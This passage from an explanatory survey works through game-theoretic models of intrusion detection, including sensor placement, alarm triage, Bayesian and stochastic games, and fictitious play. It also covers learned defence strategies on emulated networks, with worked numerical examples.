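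Their example has five sections with 5, 4, 4, 2 and 1 components. The defender has four sensors that detect 90%, 50%, 40% and 20% of the attacks in the section they monitor, and the attacker makes ten attacks. The attacker spreads them as evenly as the sections allow, hitting all three components in the two smallest sections and dividing the other seven attacks among the three larger ones. The defender rotates the three best sensors among the larger sections, for an average detection rate of (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.4)/3 = 60% in each. The weakest sensor stays in the fourth section, and the fifth has none. On average, 5.4 attacks go undetected.

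If the defender expects a single attack, the best plan is to rotate all four sensors over all five sections, which gives a 40% detection rate in each section. The table shows the result of each plan when the defender's guess is right and when it is wrong.

| Plan | Undetected, ten attacks | Undetected, one attack |
|---|---|---|
| Best for ten attacks | 5.4 | 1.0 |
| Best for one attack | 6.0 | 0.6 |

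The plan for ten attacks leaves one component unwatched, and a lone attacker who knows this attacks it and is never caught. Spreading monitoring evenly loses a smaller share of the best possible result when the defender guesses the number of attacks wrong. It is probably the better choice for a defender who doesn't know how many attacks to expect.

When sensors' views overlap, McCann and Dahan assign each component to one location in a smallest cover and use the same solution as an approximation. They tested this on a distribution network in Kentucky with 420 possible sensor locations and 492 components, where 19 locations are enough to monitor all the components. With ten sensors whose accuracy falls from 100% to 55%, the rotation catches at least 41% of attacks. It took 0.11 seconds to compute and came close to the exact equilibrium, though the gap grew with the number of sensors. The approximation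 ignores the benefit of two sensors monitoring the same component.

### An attacker who can hit everything

In the game by Lin and colleagues, the attacker has no budget limit and can attack any set of targets, using at most one route to each. The payoffs from different targets add up, so once the attacker knows the best route to each target, the decision to attack it doesn't depend on the others. Monitoring one target therefore doesn't push attacks onto another. The defender's sensors are still limited, so using them to protect one target can leave fewer for the others.

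If Chen and Leneutre's attacker can also hit any number of targets in a day, the firm, with one monitor, now watches the database 75% of the time, the mail server 25% and the print server never. The attacker hits the mail server and the print server every day and the database on 54% of days, and the firm loses 19.0 a day. If the firm kept the 58% and 42% split that was best against one attack a day, all three targets would be worth attacking every day, and the firm would lose 22.7 a day.

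Lin and colleagues also count false alarms across the whole arrangement of sensors instead of target by target. This matters when one operator handles every alarm. If ten sensors each raise a false alarm on 5% of days and their errors are independent, the operator will face at least one false alarm on about 40% of days.

In their versions where the defender moves first, an attacker might learn either the odds of each monitoring arrangement or the arrangement actually in place. In the three-target example with one attack a day, the firm loses about 10 a day to an attacker who knows the odds and 18 to one who can see where the monitor is. In the second case, the firm's best option is to watch the database all the time and accept the loss of the mail server.

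### Deciding which alarms to investigate

A defender with sensors everywhere may still be unable to investigate every alarm, like the single security officer at Axelsson's site. The limit is then on the number of investigations, and a kind of attack takes more of them to cover when more harmless events look like it.

Suppose a detector raises 5 critical, 20 medium and 100 low-level alarms a day, nearly all of them false. An attack that sets off a critical alarm is worth 30 to the attacker, a medium one 15 and a low-level one 5, but the attacker gets nothing if someone investigates the alarm. The staff can investigate ten alarms a day.

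The usual rule is to work down from the top. The staff investigate all 5 critical alarms and 5 of the 20 medium ones, so the attacker uses a medium attack and gains 11.25 on average. The equilibrium equalises the attacker's gains, as in Chen and Leneutre's game. If v is the common gain, the staff investigate a share 1 − v/30 of critical alarms and 1 − v/15 of medium ones, so

$$5\left(1-\frac{v}{30}\right)+20\left(1-\frac{v}{15}\right)=10$$

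and v = 10. The staff investigate two-thirds of the critical alarms and one-third of the medium ones, chosen at random. They ignore the low-level alarms, since those attacks are worth only 5. Skipping a critical alarm to look at a medium one seems wrong to most people, and after a successful attack it would be hard to defend to a manager, but following the severity order strictly lets the attacker gain more.

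The attacker can also create work for the staff. Setting off 20 extra harmless medium alarms a day raises v from 10 to about 12.4, even if the staff adjust their shares perfectly. An attacker who can tell when the queue is long gets the same benefit without setting off extra alarms, by waiting for a busy day. Fixed daily shares don't protect against this, so the staff would need either spare hours for busy days or a detector that raises fewer false medium alarms.

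## What if the opponent is unknown or the game goes on over time?

A defender often doesn't know whether there is an attacker. In wireless ad hoc networks, for example, devices pass on each other's messages without central equipment, and any neighbouring device may be honest or malicious. Liu, Comaniciu and Man (2006), in *A Bayesian game approach for intrusion detection in wireless ad hoc networks*, modelled a pair of such devices, one of which runs an IDS on limited battery power and has to decide whether to monitor the other.

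### A neighbour who may be malicious

Bayesian games, which John Harsanyi introduced, handle this uncertainty by adding a chance move at the start that makes the neighbour malicious with probability μ. The neighbour learns the result, but the defender knows only μ. A regular neighbour never attacks, while a malicious one chooses whether to attack.

The defender's assets are worth w, an attack costs the attacker $c_a$ and monitoring costs the defender $c_m$. With detection rate d and false-alarm rate f, the payoffs that Manshaei and colleagues reproduce are

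| | Attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | defender $(2d-1)w-c_m$, attacker $(1-d)w-c_a$ | defender $-fw-c_m$, attacker 0 |
| Don't monitor | defender $-w$, attacker $w-c_a$ | defender 0, attacker 0 |

Suppose a malicious neighbour attacks in every round. Monitoring then improves the defender's result by $2dw-c_m$ if the neighbour is malicious and worsens it by $fw+c_m$ if not. It is worthwhile only if the belief μ is above

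$$\hat\mu=\frac{fw+c_m}{(2d+f)\,w}$$

Below this threshold, the defender never monitors and a malicious neighbour always attacks. Above it, both sides randomise. A malicious neighbour attacks with probability $\hat\mu/\mu$, which keeps the overall chance of an attack at $\hat\mu$. The defender monitors with probability $(w-c_a)/(dw)$, which makes the attacker's expected gain from attacking zero.

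If w = 100, d = 0.8, f = 0.1, $c_m$ = 7 and $c_a$ = 40, the threshold is 17/170, or 10%.

| Belief that the neighbour is malicious | Attack probability if malicious | Overall attack probability | Monitoring | Defender's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 5% | 0% | 5 |
| 20% | 50% | 10% | 75% | 10 |
| 50% | 20% | 10% | 75% | 10 |
| 100% | 10% | 10% | 75% | 10 |

Growing suspicion therefore changes the monitoring rate only once, when the defender's belief that its neighbour is malicious crosses 10%. Above that level, more suspicion leaves the monitoring rate unchanged, but a malicious neighbour attacks less often. The defender's payoffs work the same way in the simplest game, where they affect the attack rate but not the monitoring rate.

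The threshold that Manshaei and colleagues print, $((1+f)w+c_m)/((2d+f-1)w)$, cannot be right because it comes to 1.67 here, and a probability cannot exceed 1. A defender who used it would never monitor anyone.

The threshold also depends on the assumption that a false alarm and a missed attack each cost $w$. If a false alarm cost 10 instead of 100, the threshold would fall from 10% to 5%. The mixed equilibrium requires a detection rate of at least $(w-c_a)/w$, which is 60% here.

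### Light and heavy monitoring

When the two devices meet repeatedly, the defender can use Bayes' rule after every round to update its belief about whether the other device is malicious. Liu and colleagues use this to combine two monitoring systems. A lightweight system supplies the evidence, and the defender switches on a heavyweight one when its belief that the other device is malicious is strong enough to justify the energy use.

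Suppose the heavyweight system has the costs and accuracy above, while the lightweight one detects 60% of attacks and raises a false alarm in 10% of rounds without one. The defender starts with a belief of 5%, so a malicious neighbour attacks. An alarm raises the belief to

$$\frac{0.05\times0.6}{0.05\times0.6+0.95\times0.1}=24\%$$

and the heavyweight system then runs in 75% of rounds. A round without an alarm lowers the belief to 2.3%, and the battery lasts longer.

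One honest neighbour in ten sets off a false alarm in the first round and comes under heavy monitoring. Three rounds without an alarm bring the defender's belief that the neighbour is malicious back below 10%, from 24% to 19.5%, 14.8% and then 9.8%. The belief falls slowly because a malicious neighbour attacks less often when under suspicion, so a round without an alarm is weaker evidence of honesty. If the defender still expected an attack in every round, one such round would cut the belief from 24% to 12%.

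These figures assume that a malicious neighbour looks only at the current round. One that plans ahead has a reason to behave well at first. Two quiet rounds lower the belief that it is malicious from 5% to 1%, and the heavyweight system then switches on after two alarms instead of one. A neighbour that can rejoin under a new identity starts again at 5%, however badly it behaved before.

### Learning from the other side's record

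In the Bayesian game, the defender knows what a malicious neighbour would gain and lose. Nguyen and colleagues drop that assumption in their paper on decision and observation errors. Each player knows only its own payoffs and learns by fictitious play, which means it counts how often the opponent has taken each action, treats those frequencies as the opponent's mixed strategy, and plays its best response to them.

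With the base-case payoffs of the simplest game, the defender monitors if attacks occurred on more than a third of past days, and the attacker attacks if the defender monitored on fewer than two-thirds of them. Suppose that on day one the attacker attacks and the defender does not monitor, and that each player does nothing when indifferent.

| Days | Attacker | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | attacks | default |
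| 2–3 | attacks | monitors |
| 4–9 | idle | monitors |
| 10–13 | idle | default |
| 14–16 | attacks | default |
| 17–24 | attacks | monitors |
| 25–42 | idle | monitors |
| 43–52 | idle | default |
| 53–58 | attacks | default |

By day 118, the attacker has attacked on 29% of days and the defender has monitored on 66%, close to the equilibrium rates of 33% and 67%. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that such frequencies converge to equilibrium in every zero-sum game, and later proofs cover nonzero-sum games in which one player has only two actions.

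The runs of unmonitored attacks grow from three days to six and then nine, because each new day changes the record less as the record gets longer. The players reach the right frequencies on average, but their choices are always predictable, so an attacker who worked out the defender's rule would know exactly which days were safe to attack.

Nguyen and colleagues avoid this by rewarding each player for randomising. They add the entropy of the player's own strategy, a measure of how unpredictable it is, with a weight τ. If Δ is the average gain from attacking instead of staying idle, the attacker's best response becomes

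$$P(\text{attack})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta/\tau}}$$

and the defender's has the same form. Instead of switching suddenly at the break-even point, each player shifts gradually from one action to the other, much like the partly random players in Rauhut and Junker's simulation.

The reward changes the equilibrium. With τ = 1, attacks settle at 36% and monitoring at 70%, close to their earlier values. With τ = 5, attacks rise to about 47% while monitoring stays at about 70%. The defender's own losses now also affect how often it monitors. At τ = 5, raising M from 15 to 30 increases monitoring from 70% to 82%, whereas the same change would not affect monitoring in the simplest game.

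### When the record is wrong

Fictitious play assumes that each player sees what the other did. But sensors make errors, and an attacker has trouble telling whether close monitoring is on. An earlier paper, *Security Games with Incomplete Information*, models each side as observing the other through a noisy channel. Nguyen and colleagues extend the analysis to more actions and to players who misjudge the noise.

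If attacks come on a share p of days, the defender's record shows a share

$$\tilde p=pd+(1-p)f$$

A defender who knows d and f can calculate $p=(\tilde p-f)/(d-f)$ and respond to that. When both players correct their records like this, the frequencies settle at the equilibrium of the game without errors. If they ignore or misjudge the errors, the frequencies settle somewhere else. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the frequencies settle in these cases when each player has two actions and the process runs in continuous time, but this doesn't guarantee that the day-by-day version converges.

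The direction of the shift depends on the detector. For example, a defender with G = −5 and M = 25 also faces an equilibrium attack rate of one in three. In this example, the players randomise very little, the attacker sees the monitoring correctly, and the defender believes its record.

| Detector | Attack rate shown in the record | True attack rate | Defender's average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 33% | 33% | 8.3 |
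| d = 0.9, f = 0.2 | 33% | 19% | 7.6 |
| d = 0.6, f = 0.05 | 33% | 52% | 9.2 |

A defender with many false alarms overestimates how common attacks are and overreacts, which deters attackers. Its mistake works like a commitment, and it ends up better off than a defender with perfect information. A defender whose detector misses many attacks underreacts and loses. The defenders can't tell from their records which situation they are in, since both records show an attack on one day in three.

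The attacker's errors change the monitoring rate instead. If the attacker mistakes one monitored day in ten for an unmonitored one, the defender has to monitor 74% of the time for the attacker to record two-thirds of days as monitored.

The correction divides by d − f, so it magnifies any error in the record, especially when the detector is poor. If the detector is only ten percentage points more likely to raise an alarm during an attack than without one, the error grows tenfold. The correction also assumes fixed error rates, but a defender usually sees more on days when it monitors closely. If close monitoring reveals 90% of attacks and other days reveal none, a defender who monitors closely two-thirds of the time sees about 60% of attacks. The true attack rate would have to reach 56% before the recorded rate reached one in three.

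Players who correct for the sensor's errors also leave some of its information unused. In fictitious play, the defender uses alarms only to estimate how often attacks occur, so at best it gets the same result as in the simplest game, with attacks on one day in three. In the 2004 game, the defender responds to each alarm as it arrives, which reduces attacks to one day in five when the detector errs a third of the time.

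Nguyen and colleagues separately treat errors in carrying out a decision, such as a command to start monitoring that never arrives. A player who knows its own error rate can allow for it. If one command in ten fails, the defender orders monitoring on 74% of days so that it happens on 67%. These errors do less harm than mistaken observations, because the opponent responds to what actually happens. Even if the defender doesn't know about the failures, the attack rate rises only from about 36% to 37.5% at τ = 1.

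### How much of the past to keep

In ordinary fictitious play, the observation on day k has a weight of 1/k, so each new day changes the defender's estimate of the attack rate less. That suits an opponent who never changes. If attacks came on 5% of the first 1,000 days and a new attacker then attacked daily, it would take 425 days of attacks for the defender's estimate to reach one in three.

*Fictitious Play with Time-Invariant Frequency Update for Network Security* (2010) instead gives each new observation a constant weight η, so older ones count for less and less. The same defender notices after 36 days with η = 0.01 and after four days with η = 0.1.

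But a large weight can make the players overreact to each other. For a game with two actions per player, Alpcan and Başar's book derives a limit on η above which play near the equilibrium drifts away from it. In the base case with τ = 1, the limit is about 0.09, so the four-day defender would keep swinging between too much monitoring and too little. Below the limit, the estimates still fluctuate. In the book's simulation with η = 0.01, they quickly came near the equilibrium and then kept moving around it.

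The book's remedy is to start with a large weight and halve it whenever the estimates have become steadier over the last 50 rounds. In the simulation, this settled much faster than ordinary fictitious play and fluctuated less. But the rule never raises the weight again. At its minimum of 0.0005, the defender in the example would take about 700 days to notice the new attacker. For a defender who expects attackers to come and go, a small constant weight is probably safer, even though the estimates never settle.

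### A system whose condition changes

Fictitious play repeats the same game, but today's monitoring can also change tomorrow's situation. An analyst who checks a server may also patch it, and a neglected server accumulates weaknesses. A stochastic game, or Markov game, represents this with several small games, one for each state of the system. The players' actions determine both the day's payoffs and the probability of each possible next state.

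The example in Alpcan and Başar's book has one system that is either vulnerable or not. The game is zero-sum, so the table gives only the attacker's payoffs.

| Attacker's payoff | Attack, monitored | Attack, unmonitored | Idle, monitored | Idle, unmonitored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not vulnerable | −5 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Vulnerable | −3 | 11 | 2 | 0 |

"Monitoring" here includes maintenance, so it changes the chance that the system is not vulnerable the next day.

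| State today | Chance of "not vulnerable" tomorrow, after monitoring | Without monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Not vulnerable | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Vulnerable | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The players give tomorrow's payoffs 0.3 times the weight of today's, the next day's 0.09 times, and so on. This is equivalent to a 70% chance each day that the game ends, perhaps because the attacker loses interest.

Suppose each state is treated as a separate one-day game. In equilibrium, when the system is not vulnerable, the defender monitors 62.5% of the time, the attacker attacks 6.25% of the time, and the defender's average loss is 0.625. When the system is vulnerable, the defender monitors 68.75% of the time, the attacker attacks 12.5% of the time, and the average loss rises to 1.375.

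To solve the whole game, we add to each payoff the discounted value of the state that follows. Let $V_n$ and $V_v$ be the defender's total expected loss when it starts in the "not vulnerable" and "vulnerable" states. At the one-day monitoring rates, the chance of a non-vulnerable system tomorrow is 0.6 from the first state and 0.6125 from the second, so

$$V_n=0.625+0.3\,(0.6\,V_n+0.4\,V_v)$$

$$V_v=1.375+0.3\,(0.6125\,V_n+0.3875\,V_v)$$

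The solution is $V_n$ = 1.02 and $V_v$ = 1.77. Alpcan and Başar print 1.1 and 1.7, which are slightly off. They compute the values by value iteration, which starts with any guess, solves the small game in each state, uses the results as the new guess and repeats. With a starting guess of zero, the first three rounds give 0.63, 0.90 and 0.99 for $V_n$.

| | Not vulnerable | Vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
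| Monitoring, one-day game | 62.5% | 68.75% |
| Monitoring, stochastic game | 62.5% | 68.75% |
| Attacks, one-day game | 6.25% | 12.5% |
| Attacks, stochastic game | 5.1% | 11.7% |

The monitoring rates don't change because they have to leave the attacker indifferent between attacking and not attacking, and that choice has no effect on the next day's state. The attacker's expected future payoff is therefore the same either way.

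The attack rates fall because monitoring now also raises the chance of starting tomorrow in the better state, which reduces the defender's loss by 0.75. In a non-vulnerable system, monitoring raises that chance by 0.8, so the discounted benefit is 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.18. This lowers the net loss from monitoring on a day without an attack from 1 to 0.82, and the break-even attack rate from 1/16 to 0.82/16. In a vulnerable system, the benefit is 0.13, and the break-even rate falls from 2/16 to 1.87/16.

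Suppose the attacker kept to the one-day rates anyway. The defender's loss today would then be the same whether or not it monitored, but monitoring would leave a better system tomorrow. So the defender would monitor every day, and its total loss starting from the non-vulnerable state would fall from 1.02 to 0.93. The attacker would do better to stop.

With a discount factor of 0.9, which seems more realistic if a round is a day, the attack rates fall further, to 2.9% and 10%. If the future benefit of monitoring were greater than its cost today, the defender would monitor every day and attacks would stop.

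In this example, the defender's best policy is the one it would follow if it considered only today's payoffs, because attacks are assumed to have no lasting effect. If an unmonitored attack on a non-vulnerable system also gave the attacker a back door with a future value of 5, the attacker's benefit would rise from 10 to 15 and the monitoring rate from 62.5% to 71%. Many real intrusions give attackers this kind of lasting access, so a defender who uses one-day payoffs probably monitors too little.

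Alpcan and Başar model such attacks on a corporate network that has a web server, a database and administrator accounts. The game's states show which of these the attacker controls, and one more state represents an attacker who has scanned the network but not broken in. The model therefore includes much of the sequence of an attack that the simplest game leaves out, but the number of states grows quickly with the size of the network. Ten machines that are each either compromised or not have 1,024 possible states, and thirty have more than a billion.

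### Changing sensors and limited observations

A change in the sensors can alter the game even when the protected system stays the same. The 2004 paper extends its continuous-kernel game to a sensor network whose quality varies over time. Hammar lists a simulation of the repeated game as a contribution.

The one-attack base case shows what can happen if the players solve each day's game separately. Let the net effect of detection be 1 when the sensors work perfectly.

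| Net effect of detection | Attack effort | Monitoring effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 1.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.64 | 1.19 |
| 0.2 | 0.89 | 1.09 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

As the sensors deteriorate, attacks more than double while monitoring barely changes, so a manager who tracked only monitoring hours would not notice the problem. The defender should repair the sensors, an action this game doesn't include, rather than monitor much more, because monitoring through bad sensors achieves little.

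In their 2006 paper on limited observations, Alpcan and Başar include the sensor reports in a zero-sum stochastic game and examine what players can do when they lack some of the information needed to solve it. If one player's strategy is fixed and known, the other faces an ordinary planning problem with random events, called a Markov decision process. The defender who monitors every day against an attacker who keeps to the one-day rates faces this kind of problem.

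When a player doesn't know the transition probabilities, it can use Q-learning. It keeps a score for each combination of state and actions, and after every round it moves the relevant score part of the way toward the payoff it received plus the discounted value of the state it reached. For example, if the system is not vulnerable, the defender catches an attack, and the system stays in the same state, the payoff plus the discounted value is −5 + 0.3 × 1.02 = −4.69. A score of −4.5 that moves a tenth of the way toward −4.69 becomes −4.52.

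Learning this way takes a lot of experience because attacks are rare in equilibrium. In the example, an unmonitored attack on a non-vulnerable system happens on about 1.2% of days, so the defender would need some 8,600 days to see a hundred of them, and it would have to notice them even though it wasn't monitoring at the time. Learning on a live network therefore looks impractical unless the rounds are very short, which is one reason researchers train such strategies in simulation before trying them on emulated networks.

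### Choosing which detection rules to run

A defender has to choose how to configure an IDS as well as how much to monitor. Snort, a widely used open-source IDS, had nearly 10,000 rules in 51 categories in the version that Manshaei and colleagues describe. Running them all slows the system down, but omitting some leaves gaps in detection. Quanyan Zhu and Başar (2009) modelled this as a zero-sum stochastic game in which the defender chooses which libraries of rules to load and the attacker chooses an attack. Their choices together determine whether the system stays healthy. Zhu and Başar also proved that Q-learning finds the equilibrium policies under mild conditions on the step size.

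PRISM, a program that checks models with random events, comes with a small version of this game, PRISM's *Intrusion Detection Policies*. The defender can run one of two libraries. The damage to a healthy system is

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Library 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Library 2 | 0.5 | 0 |

Library 2 gives partial protection against attack 1, while library 1 gives none against attack 2. If only one round remains, the defender runs library 2 two-thirds of the time and the expected damage is 1/3. As in the simplest game, the defender has to keep the random choice secret. If the attacker could see it, the damage would be at least 0.5.

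In a compromised system, every entry in the table is higher by 1. With the wrong library, a healthy system can become compromised with some probability, so with two rounds left the defender must consider damage in the next round as well as the current one. A compromised system can also fail, but that matters only when more than two rounds remain.

| Chance that a mismatch compromises the system | Use of library 1 in the first of two rounds | Expected damage over both rounds |
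|---|---|---|
| 20% | 37% | 0.78 |
| 80% | 42% | 1.09 |

The defender uses library 1 more often than the one-third of the time that would be best in a single round. The two attacks do different amounts of immediate damage, but either can compromise the system, which causes the same future damage. The more that future damage matters, the closer the defender comes to using the two libraries equally. The best policy is random and favours library 2 in every case examined with PRISM, for up to four rounds.

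Planning ahead reduces the damage here, unlike in the example with vulnerabilities, because the attacker's choice also affects the next state. If a mismatch compromises the system 80% of the time, a defender who keeps to the one-round mix suffers damage of up to 1.20 over the two rounds, compared with 1.09 for a defender who plans ahead.

All of these games assume that the defender knows which state the system is in. A defender who relies on an IDS usually doesn't, because the IDS can be silent whether the system is healthy or compromised. The Response and Recovery Engine of Saman Zonouz and colleagues (2009), described by Manshaei and colleagues, takes this into account. It estimates the state from uncertain alerts. Then, acting as the leader in the game, it picks the response that minimises the worst damage the attacker could still do after seeing it. To keep the number of states manageable,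 each computer has its own local engine, and a central engine takes over only when a local one can no longer restore its machine.

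## Have these models been tested, and where do their numbers come from?

Researchers have tested strategies from these games on simulated and emulated networks, and some did better than standard tools. The payoffs in the games are mostly educated guesses. The effect of a wrong guess depends on which payoff is wrong and by how much, and it can be calculated exactly for the simplest game.

### Five payoffs, two ratios

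Rescaling one player's payoffs, or adding the same constant to all of them, leaves the equilibrium of the simplest game unchanged. The reason lies in the defender's choice between monitoring and the default response. Monitoring is better when

$$p(G+M)-(1-p)F>0$$

Adding a constant to the payoffs changes the average payoff of both actions by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Multiplying the payoffs by a positive number k multiplies the left side by k, so its sign stays the same.

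Setting k to 1/F shows that only the ratio of F to G + M matters for the defender. For the attacker, only the ratio of B to L matters. The equilibrium odds of an attack and of monitoring are these two ratios:

$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}=\frac{F}{G+M},\qquad \frac{q^*}{1-q^*}=\frac{B}{L}$$

Doubling F therefore doubles the odds of an attack, and doubling L halves the odds of monitoring. For small errors, the slopes are

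$$\frac{\partial p^*}{\partial F}=\frac{G+M}{(F+G+M)^2},\qquad \frac{\partial p^*}{\partial M}=\frac{\partial p^*}{\partial G}=\frac{-F}{(F+G+M)^2}$$

$$\frac{\partial q^*}{\partial B}=\frac{L}{(B+L)^2},\qquad \frac{\partial q^*}{\partial L}=\frac{-B}{(B+L)^2}$$

In the base case (F = 10, M = 15, G = 5, B = 10, L = 5), one more unit of F raises the attack rate by about 2.2 percentage points, and one more unit of L lowers the monitoring rate by about 4.4 points. The table shows the effects of larger errors.

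| Payoff | Rate it affects | Half the true value | True value | Twice the true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | attack | 20% | 33% | 50% |
| M | attack | 44% | 33% | 22% |
| B | monitoring | 50% | 67% | 80% |
| L | monitoring | 80% | 67% | 50% |

If G isn't negative, a twofold error in one payoff moves either rate by at most about 17 percentage points. If G is negative, an error in M can have a larger effect. For example, when G = −5 and M = 25, halving M raises the attack rate from 33% to 57%. A tenfold error in L moves the monitoring rate to 17% or 95%, and an estimate of what an anonymous attacker stands to lose could easily be off by that much.

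Errors in L can also raise the defender's loss more than errors in F. The defender with G = −5 and M = 25 loses 8.33 a day in equilibrium. If this defender believes that L is 10 when it is actually 5, and keeps monitoring half the time, attacks come every day and it loses 15. If it believes that L is 2.5, it monitors 80% of the time, nobody attacks, and it loses 8. A defender who is unsure about L should therefore lean towards a low estimate. Twofold errors in F change the equilibrium attack rate to 20% or 50%, but the true loss only to 7.67 or 9.17.

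### Records, experts and guesses

A firm can estimate some of its payoffs from its own records. Timesheets show how long analysts spend on false alarms, and past incidents show what repairs cost. But the records include only the intrusions that somebody eventually found, so they are less reliable for estimating M, the loss from a missed attack. They contain almost nothing about B and L.

*Game-Theoretic Malware Detection* (2020) uses a game in which the defender commits to a random choice among sets of detection tools. Some of its parameters express subjective trade-offs that data cannot settle, such as the relative importance of false positives and false negatives. The paper varied these over a wide range, and the results did not change qualitatively. The optimised random choice beat both several fixed choices of tools and a uniformly random choice. This is good evidence for the ranking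 of strategies, but errors that leave the ranking unchanged can still change the recommended rates a great deal. In the simplest game, the advice to randomise holds for any positive L, but the recommended monitoring rate rises from 50% to 80% as L falls from 10 to 2.5.

Rehak, Pechoucek and colleagues (2011), in *Game Theoretical Adaptation Model for Intrusion Detection System*, started from the payoff table in Chen and Leneutre's game with many targets and showed its assumptions to system administrators, the people who would use the payoffs. The administrators thought it too strong to assume that the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses, and that the costs of monitoring and handling alarms are proportional to that amount. Rehak and colleagues relaxed both. Administrators can probably judge the form of a payoff table more reliably than they can supply its numbers.

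### An IDS that attacks itself

Rehak and colleagues worked on an IDS that looks for departures from a network's usual behaviour and reconfigures itself as that behaviour changes. The reconfiguration reduces false alarms but gives attackers something new to exploit.

One way to choose the settings of an intrusion-detection system (IDS) is to solve a game before installing the system and then keep the settings fixed. This works on a stable network, but detection rates reportedly vary widely with the background traffic. Another way is to let the IDS build the game from the attacks it observes, but an attacker can then run a series of irrelevant attacks to push it towards the wrong settings.

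Rehak and colleagues insert a small sample of simulated attacks into real traffic and measure how the detection system responds. This gives each configuration's false-alarm rate and its chance of detecting each type of attack. The system uses these numbers to fill in the payoff tables and solves a new game in every time interval.

Suppose that an undetected attack does damage of 10 and that two configurations raise equally many false alarms.

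| | Detects scans | Detects password guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration 1 | 90% | 40% |
| Configuration 2 | 50% | 80% |

If the system always uses configuration 1, an attacker who knows this guesses passwords and does damage of 6 on average. If it always uses configuration 2, the attacker scans instead and does 5. If the system chooses at random, using configuration 1 in three intervals out of eight on average, both attacks do 3.5. If the traffic then changes, and the inserted attacks show that configuration 2 catches only 60% of password guessing, the best share for configuration 1 falls to one interval in six and the damage rises to 4.33. Keeping the old share would raise it to 4.75.

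The inserted attacks can be used to measure the detection rate, but somebody still has to supply the damage figure of 10. Measuring the rate also takes a fair number of attacks. If the system catches 40 of 50, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere between 69% and 91%, which is barely enough to show that it exceeds the base case's break-even rate of two-thirds.

Rehak and colleagues tested the method on a simplified and modified commercial IDS, using both inserted attacks and real attacks on the monitored network. The game-based settings did at least as well as those from direct optimisation. This result is encouraging but hard to assess, because the two-page paper gives no detection rates or false-alarm counts, and two of its authors also worked for a security company. The team favoured max-min, the safe strategy from the simplest game, for future prototypes. It gave very consistent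 results, takes almost no computation and requires no estimate of the attacker's payoffs.

### Placing detectors in a simulated network

In *A Malware Detector Placement Game for Intrusion Detection*, Schmidt, Alpcan and colleagues (2007) modelled the choice of where to put malware detectors on a network as a zero-sum Markov game between an IDS and attackers who send malware across the network. They derived optimal strategies for both sides, then ran them in an agent-based network simulation and compared static with dynamic placement. Alpcan and Başar's later book includes a section on a malware filter placement game, with simulations.

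In the example with a database, a mail server and a print server, the firm loses 18 a day if its only monitor always watches the database, but 9.9 if the monitor moves at random in the equilibrium proportions.

Simulation adds realistic traffic to this kind of calculation. Bye, Schmidt and colleagues describe a simulator called NeSSi in *Application-level simulation for network security*. It generates attacks automatically and lets researchers plug in their own detection algorithms. Researchers also program the attackers in such a simulation, so the results can show how well a placement copes with those attackers, but not whether real ones choose targets as the game predicts.

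### Strategies learned by self-play

In *Finding Effective Security Strategies through Reinforcement Learning and Self-Play*, Hammar and Stadler (2020) have an attacker program and a defender program learn strategies by playing each other many times. Both start with random strategies and improve by reinforcement learning, which makes a program more likely to repeat actions that led to good results.

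The network consists of the attacker's computer, two intermediate machines and a target. Each has a defence score from 0 to 9 against each of four kinds of attack, and a detection score. In each round the attacker either scans a machine or adds one point to an attack on it, and breaks in when the attack score exceeds the defence score. The defender adds one point to a defence or detection score. A failed attack on a machine with a detection score of 1 has a one in ten chance of detection.

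In one scenario, every machine has one weak spot with a defence score of 1, so breaking in takes two attempts, the first of which fails. An attacker who knows the weak spots and faces an idle defender has to break into an intermediate machine and then the target, and succeeds 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time.

The learned strategies resembled what a sensible person would do, and the method outperformed two baselines. Getting both programs to settle on stable strategies remained difficult. The winner gets 1 and the loser −1, so the payoffs don't have to be estimated, but this leaves out the costs of monitoring and false alarms.

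In *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers*, Hammar and Stadler (2023) used the three-state stopping game from *Learning Security Strategies through Game Play and Optimal Stopping* and based part of it on measurements. They built a working copy of a company network with 31 devices, simulated clients and Snort, the open-source IDS. They recorded alerts with and without an intrusion during 23,000 intervals of 30 seconds, about eight days in total. The learning programs then trained in a faster simulation that drew its alerts from these records.

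The attacker chooses when to start an intrusion and when to stop. The defender must use seven responses in order, from revoking user certificates to cutting off all outside traffic at the gateway. Hammar and Stadler proved that, against any fixed attacker strategy, the defender has a best response in which it takes the next step when its belief that an intrusion is under way passes a threshold. The thresholds never fall as the responses become more drastic. Learning a best response therefore means finding seven thresholds. The proof assumes that heavier alert traffic is stronger evidence of an intrusion, which was almost always true in their measurements.

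In training, each program repeatedly learned a best response to the mixture of strategies the other had used so far. The strategies stabilised after about 100 rounds. Hammar and Stadler compared the result with two fixed rules on the emulated network.

| Defender's rule | Average length of intrusion | Effect on clients |
|---|---|---|
| Learned strategy | 2 intervals | blocks some client traffic |
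| Respond once Snort has dropped 100 packets | 3 intervals | blocks slightly less than the learned strategy |
| Respond to any alert | close to 0 | blocks the most, usually before any intrusion starts |

The learned strategy also blocked the most attacker traffic. The two fixed rules did worse as the attacker learned, while the learned strategy improved.

Hammar and Stadler measured the alerts but chose the payoffs. When the defender has only one response left, it gains 20 for using it during an intrusion, loses 2 for using it when there is none, and loses 1 for each interval of intrusion. The penalty for cutting off every client by mistake is therefore the same as for two intervals, or one minute, of intrusion. In a single round of the simplest game, these payoffs (F = 2, G = 20, M = 1) would justify disconnecting the company at a 9% chance of an intrusion, and most companies would want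 stronger evidence. According to the paper's appendix, the payoffs and the learning algorithm's settings all came from a grid search, which means trying many combinations. That is a normal way to tune an algorithm, but it can't show how much an outage costs a company.

### When the model is wrong

Hammar, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures*, dropped the assumption that the players have a correct model of an unchanging network. They call it unrealistic because networks change constantly and defenders misread attackers. In 2017, many organisations mistook the NotPetya malware, whose purpose was destruction, for ransomware and responded accordingly.

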